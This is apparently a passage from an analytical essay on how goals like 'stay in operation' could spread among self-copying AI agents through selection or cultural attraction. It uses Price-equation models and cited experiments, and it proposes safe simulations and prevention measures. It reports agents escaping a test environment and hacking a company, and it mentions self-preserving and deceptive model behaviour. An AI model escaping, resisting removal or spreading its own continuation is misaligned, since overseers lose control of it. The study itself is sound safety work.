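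There is less evidence on whether such agents could survive for long. A commenter on Boudry's article describes an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, hacked the company Hugging Face and kept moving between public services over a weekend. If this account is accurate, agents can already keep operating for days, but the commenter doesn't describe generations of agents whose goals could change.

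In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models can both copy themselves and evolve. The models were tiny, and each inherited a text that served as its genome. Running this text as a program trained a new model to write the same text, and mistakes in the writing served as mutations. Each model in a population of 100 had a fixed amount of computation, so models that copied themselves accurately and with less computation left more working descendants.

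At first, only 5.5% of a model's offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, 92% were, and all the surviving models had inherited the same two mutations. So selection can act quickly on language models. It can also make transmission more faithful, which strengthens selection.

In three other experiments, Hintze followed single lineages that carried extra content. The first carried a controller for a simple game, and Hintze selected models by their score. The controller's score rose from about half the maximum to the maximum in 107 steps. The second lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection, and 26 of them had changed after 300 steps. The third carried a story, which lost 40% of its length. An AI agent's original goal might decay in the same way if it did not affect how often the agent was copied, unless successors could restore the goal from other evidence.

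Copying can also be too faithful for evolution to continue. In some populations, the models copied their weights directly and added random changes. Twelve of these populations evolved a way to switch the changes off. Models that copied themselves exactly had no defective offspring, so they took over and evolution stopped.

Hintze also tried to make a larger model reproduce by teaching. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which is small by current standards, and the child learned from text that the parent generated. After two billion tokens, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. This took about two days on a data-centre chip. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better-trained children would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

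Capable agents are more likely to reproduce by copying their weights exactly. Most of the variation among the copies would then have to come from their prompts, memories and fine-tuning. Agents rewrite these parts, so the variation required for selection would often come from the same process that produces cultural attraction.

### What selection needs

For selection to maintain a goal, successors must inherit it faithfully enough. Suppose that agents can get the goal only from a predecessor. In the formula for goal K, this means setting the rate of gain to zero. The goal then survives only if w₁(1 − b) is greater than w₀, where w₁ and w₀ are the numbers of successors that agents with and without the goal leave, and b is the share of holders' successors that lose it. The long-run share of agents with the goal is

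p = [w₁(1 − b) − w₀] / (w₁ − w₀)

or zero if this is negative. The results for two copying advantages are:

| Holders' successors that lose the goal | Long-run share with a 5% advantage | Long-run share with a 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 97% |
| 4% | 16% | 88% |
| 10% | 0% | 70% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

A small advantage won't help a goal spread if agents often drop the goal. The advantage must also last. Boudry observes that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, so a trait that helps an agent spread this month may hinder it the next. If a goal has a 5% advantage for ten handovers and then a 5% disadvantage for another ten, its share of the population ends up roughly where it began.

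Selection also takes time, especially if the goal starts out rare. Lo and Zhao prove that Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long when few individuals have the best behaviour at the start. With a 5% advantage and perfect inheritance, a goal held by one agent in a million takes about 283 handovers to reach half the population. That is more than five years at one handover a week, or less than five hours at one a minute.

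But very short generations don't always help selection as much as Hendrycks suggests. Suppose operators delete 5% fewer of the agents with the goal "stay in operation" each month. If agents hand over every minute, a 30-day month has 43,200 handovers, and the advantage at each is only about one in a million. If the agents also rewrite their instructions each time, even a tiny bias in the rewriting could outweigh selection. Short generations speed up selection only when the advantage arises at each copying, as it would if agents with the goal always made more copies.

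Finally, as in Henrich and Boyd's first model, selection requires several goals, each of which successors can inherit without changing it into a different one.

### Selection among model families

The alternatives can come from different language models. In the earlier example of models A and B, the goal "stay in operation" settled at 89% among agents running on A and 11% among those on B. Suppose that half of all agents run on each model, that each successor runs on its predecessor's model, and that agents on A leave 10% more successors because A is cheaper to run.

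The overall share of agents with the goal rises from 50% to 67% after ten handovers and 85% after 30, because more and more agents run on A. Attraction determines how common the goal is within each family, while selection between the families determines which attractor most agents are near.

The goal gives no advantage here, since agents on A leave more successors whether or not they have it. The whole rise still counts as selection in the Price equation. The covariance between having the goal and leaving successors is positive, and the transformation term is zero because gains and losses of the goal cancel out within each family. If B were the cheaper model, the goal would become rarer, though it would still have no effect on how many successors an agent leaves.

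For now, customers and developers do most of this selection, so it is a form of domestication. They may choose a model for its price or coding ability and get its other dispositions too. If tests reveal the attractors, they may also choose between them deliberately. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has made models better aligned, because companies that want to release new models need good ways to align them.

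If AI agents copied themselves without supervision, selection would favor those that succeeded more often. Suppose agents running on the two Qwen models succeeded at the rates found in the tests, and each agent made the same number of attempts and then stopped. The share running on the model that was better at copying would rise from 1% to about 72% in ten rounds. The goals that model's agents tended to have would also spread, even if those goals were unrelated to its skill at copying.

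Selection among families has few rounds, since companies release new models only every few months, but one decision can move thousands of agents to another model at once. The longer-term effect of this selection depends on whether new models keep their predecessors' dispositions. In the *SurvAIval* tests, Gemini 4 Argon showed self-preserving behaviour far less often than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. If such large changes are common, one model's success is weak evidence of the goals that agents using the next model will drift towards.

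## How could one tell which process produced a population's goals?

The two histories of the bookkeepers ended with the same count, so a snapshot of a population can't show whether selection or attraction made a goal common. A record of how the goal spread may not settle the question either. In Mesoudi's simulations, selection produced an S-shaped curve that started slowly, sped up and levelled off, while biased transformation produced a steady rise to the maximum. But he warns against relying on the shape, because transformation can also produce an S-shaped curve if individuals differ in the strength of their bias.

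Population size is another possible clue. Both Mesoudi and Acerbi et al. found that selection works faster in larger populations, while biased transformation takes equally long at any population size. The effect on selection depends on how selection works. Some of Mesoudi's learners adopt the best trait in the whole population, and a larger population is more likely to contain a very good one. In the goal K example, holders of K have a fixed copying advantage, so their share would rise about as fast among 100 agents as among 10,000, apart from chance.

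Comparing successors with their predecessors is more informative. Acerbi and colleagues started some populations far from the favoured form. Under selection, new items differed from their sources by about the same amount throughout, and the population moved in small steps. Under convergent transformation, the differences were large at first and soon shrank.

An experimenter could compare the two explanations safely in a closed simulation, where the agents have no internet access and a program outside their control makes all the copies. The experimenter could use two harmless goals, one useful to a bookkeeper, such as saving a second copy of the ledger, and one arbitrary, such as listing invoices in reverse alphabetical order. If means-end reasoning rebuilds goals, successors should restore the ledger goal far more often than the invoice goal. Selection would spread both goals equally if the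 program gave their holders the same copying advantage.

### Opposite starting points

The simplest experiment starts some populations with no holders of a goal and others with nothing but holders. In the goal K example, holders left 1.1 successors each, 10% of non-holders' successors gained the goal, and 2% of holders' successors lost it. With these rates, the shares would be:

| Holders at the start | Process | After 1 handover | After 10 | Long run |
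|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Transformation alone | 10% | 60% | 83% |
| None | Selection alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Both | 10% | 71% | 90% |
| All | Transformation alone | 98% | 88% | 83% |
| All | Selection alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | Both | 98% | 91% | 90% |

The first few handovers are better evidence of which process is at work than the end point is. Populations starting from opposite extremes would also meet if selection were almost entirely responsible and agents switched goals very rarely, because selection can spread a goal that a single agent picked up by accident. If switching rates were 100 times lower, the populations would meet with 99.8% of agents holding the goal, but only about 1 in 1,000 successors would gain it at the first handover, instead of 100 in 1,000.

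A population in which no agent holds the goal might also fail to acquire it because its notes contain a rival goal that is itself an attractor. Some populations should therefore start with blank notes and others with a rival goal.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model rewrite a small program 300 times in a chain, accepting every valid version so that there was no selection. They ran 150 chains, pairing 50 wordings of the instruction with each of three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program produced about 143.

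The size of the starting program made only a modest difference to how many forms each chain visited. This is good evidence that rewriting by a language model keeps returning to a few forms. It is weaker evidence for a common attractor, because two chains can each visit ten forms without sharing any.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* measured whether separate runs became more alike. Over ten generations of language models, a measure of the difference between runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Filtering the text for quality, which is a kind of selection, roughly halved the speed of convergence. The runs were similar at the start, so this was a milder test than starting them at opposite extremes.

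### Equal numbers of successors

If every agent must leave exactly one successor, selection between agents can't change how common a goal is. If 20% of a population held goal K, that share would stay at 20% under exact copying. With the usual switching rates, it would rise to 28% at the next handover, compared with 29% in a population where holders of K keep their copying advantage. With 1,000 agents, chance could easily hide a one-point gap, so the comparison needs many handovers or many runs.

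Equal copying can also remove a reason for having the goal. An agent that knows others may replace it has a reason to protect itself, and it loses that reason once it knows it will be copied. The goal might then become rarer because a factor of attraction has gone, which would look as if selection had been maintaining it. The agents should therefore receive the same information in both populations.

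Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They ran populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their system prompts, and had them solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while another ignored mistakes but charged agents for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The language model wrote the new agent's prompt by revising the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

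In a neutral condition, a program replaced two random agents each round, using rewritten prompts from other random agents. Some prompts still left more descendants than others, but only by chance. The agents never learned about payments or bankruptcy, so the neutral condition removed selection without changing what they had reason to do. Each condition had ten runs, with these averages:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Replacements per round |
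|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 0.74 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.99 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 2 |

Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the longer answers in the market with fines, which did not differ clearly from those in the neutral condition.

Rewriting may have had an effect too. Accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, compared with 57 points under fines. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting. The difference between the two rises doesn't measure the effect of selection, because the neutral populations had almost three times as many replacements and therefore more rewriting.

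The market that charged for tokens is easier to interpret, because its turnover matched that of the neutral condition. If rewriting had any direction, it was towards longer and more accurate answers, but selection for short answers overcame it. The experiment was about ways of working rather than goals, but some late prompts read like statements of purpose, such as "You exist only to compute and submit".

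Some other simulations can't make this comparison because their design leaves out biased transformation. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measured how well agents with three different personas did against one another. It then used the replicator dynamics, in which no persona can turn into another, to calculate which personas would survive. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users imitated more successful users for 2,000 generations. Each user's choice of model and general attitude also had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing to a random alternative. The populations settled around what the paper calls an attractor, but changes with no preferred direction can't produce an attractor in the narrow sense.

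### The same notes, a different model

Another experiment gives agents from two model families the same set of notes, half of which contain goal K. If agents copy their notes exactly and leave equal numbers of successors, K's share stays at 50% in both families. If the first family has the usual switching rates and the second has the opposite ones, K's share after one handover is 54% in the first and 46% in the second. After ten handovers, it is 74% and 26%.

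A difference between the families would be strong evidence that their dispositions matter. If they did not differ, the result would be harder to interpret, because they may share a bias from training on similar text, or any capable model might work out that a bookkeeper needs a second copy of the ledger. To test for means-end reasoning, the experimenter should also change the task, for example by telling some agents that another system already backs up the ledger. If the goal then becomes rarer in both families, the task was the reason for it.

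Gurkan and colleagues gave seven models the same starting program and the same four instructions. In 300 rewrites, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs, all with one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. The models ranked in much the same order under all four instructions, but each model was run only once with each instruction.

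The wording of the instruction also mattered. In 30 chains with one Gemini model, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures per chain, while asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. An experimenter who changes the model must therefore keep the wording fixed, and should repeat the comparison with other wordings.

Selection makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a donation game, and the top half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those running on GPT-4o. The choice of model evidently affected cooperation, but it could have changed either the strategies that agents passed on or which strategies succeeded.

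### A record of ancestry

In the remaining experiment, copying and rewriting both happen freely, and a log records each agent's parent, goals and number of successors. The experimenter can then calculate the selection and transformation terms of the Price equation at each handover, along with the switching rates. If only one of the two processes is operating, the term for the other is zero.

Family trees can also help distinguish the two processes. If selection made a goal common, most holders should descend from a few early holders, whereas attraction should produce holders in many unrelated lines. In the market that charged for tokens, an average of 93% of the final population descended from the most successful of the 20 founding agents. The figure was 47% in the market with fines and 32% in the neutral condition. Since chance can also concentrate ancestry, as it did in the neutral condition,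 the log should be compared with one from a neutral population.

A goal can also spread or decline because it happens to accompany something else. In the token market, accuracy collapsed even though nobody charged agents for it, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. This would still count as selection against accuracy in the Price equation. To find out whether a goal itself helps its holders, the experimenter could add it to a random half of the starting prompts and see whether those agents leave more successors.

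A bias in how goals are passed on can go undetected if the agents that have it are never copied. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes hypothetical individuals who are very sick and would pass on a strongly altered trait, but never reproduce. The transformation term is zero in this case because it weights parents by their number of offspring. Similarly, a company might never copy the agents most inclined to add goal K, and the bias would appear only when the company changed which agents it copied. A simulation can avoid this problem by having every agent write instructions for a successor before the program decides which instructions to use.

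Finally, influence has to run in one direction. Nettle gives the example of two people who keep revising each other's theory, so neither is simply the ancestor of the other. Agents that edit a shared file would be in the same position. The first simulations should therefore let each agent read only one predecessor's notes, even though real agents may often have more than one predecessor.

### Consequences for prevention

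The advice here is an inference from the models, because nobody appears to have compared these measures in populations of agents with changing goals.

Removing the agents that hold an unwanted goal works well if selection alone maintains it. Once every holder is gone, exact copying can't bring the goal back. If 1% of the remaining agents still had the goal, a 10% copying advantage would take nearly 50 handovers to return it to half the population.

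Removing a goal has little lasting effect if attraction produced it. With the rates for goal K and no copying advantage, 10% of agents would hold the goal again one handover after its removal, and 60% after ten, because agents that never had it would write it in. Repeated checks could keep the goal rare, but only for as long as they continued. Catching 90% of holders at every handover would keep the share at about 11% before each check and 1% after it.

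Changing the agents' shared dispositions or their environment deals with attraction more directly. If retraining cut the rate of gaining the goal from 10% to 1%, the long-run share would fall from 83% to 33% without any agents being removed. Retraining might achieve this, since assistant training moved the attractors in the chains run by Perez and colleagues, but it might also create a new attractor. A company could instead give its agents a reliable standby, like the email agent's, or reword the instruction for writing a successor's prompt. If agents copied their prompts exactly and selection maintained the goal, none of these changes would help much, and the company would have to change which agents it copies.

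Copying good instructions faithfully protects them from drift, but it also preserves the differences that selection acts on. Suppose holders of goal K leave 1.1 successors and nobody holds the goal at first. With the usual switching rates, K's share passes 50% at the sixth handover and settles at 90%. With rates 100 times lower, it takes about 48 handovers to pass 50% but settles at 99.8%. Faithful copying therefore delays K's spread, which helps only if somebody monitors which agents are leaving more copies.

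A company could avoid much of this trade-off by giving every new agent the same approved instructions instead of its predecessor's version. If each agent still adapted the approved text to its own job, 10% might add goal K, but the share would stay at 10% because no successor would inherit the addition. Successors would also lose anything useful their predecessors had learned.
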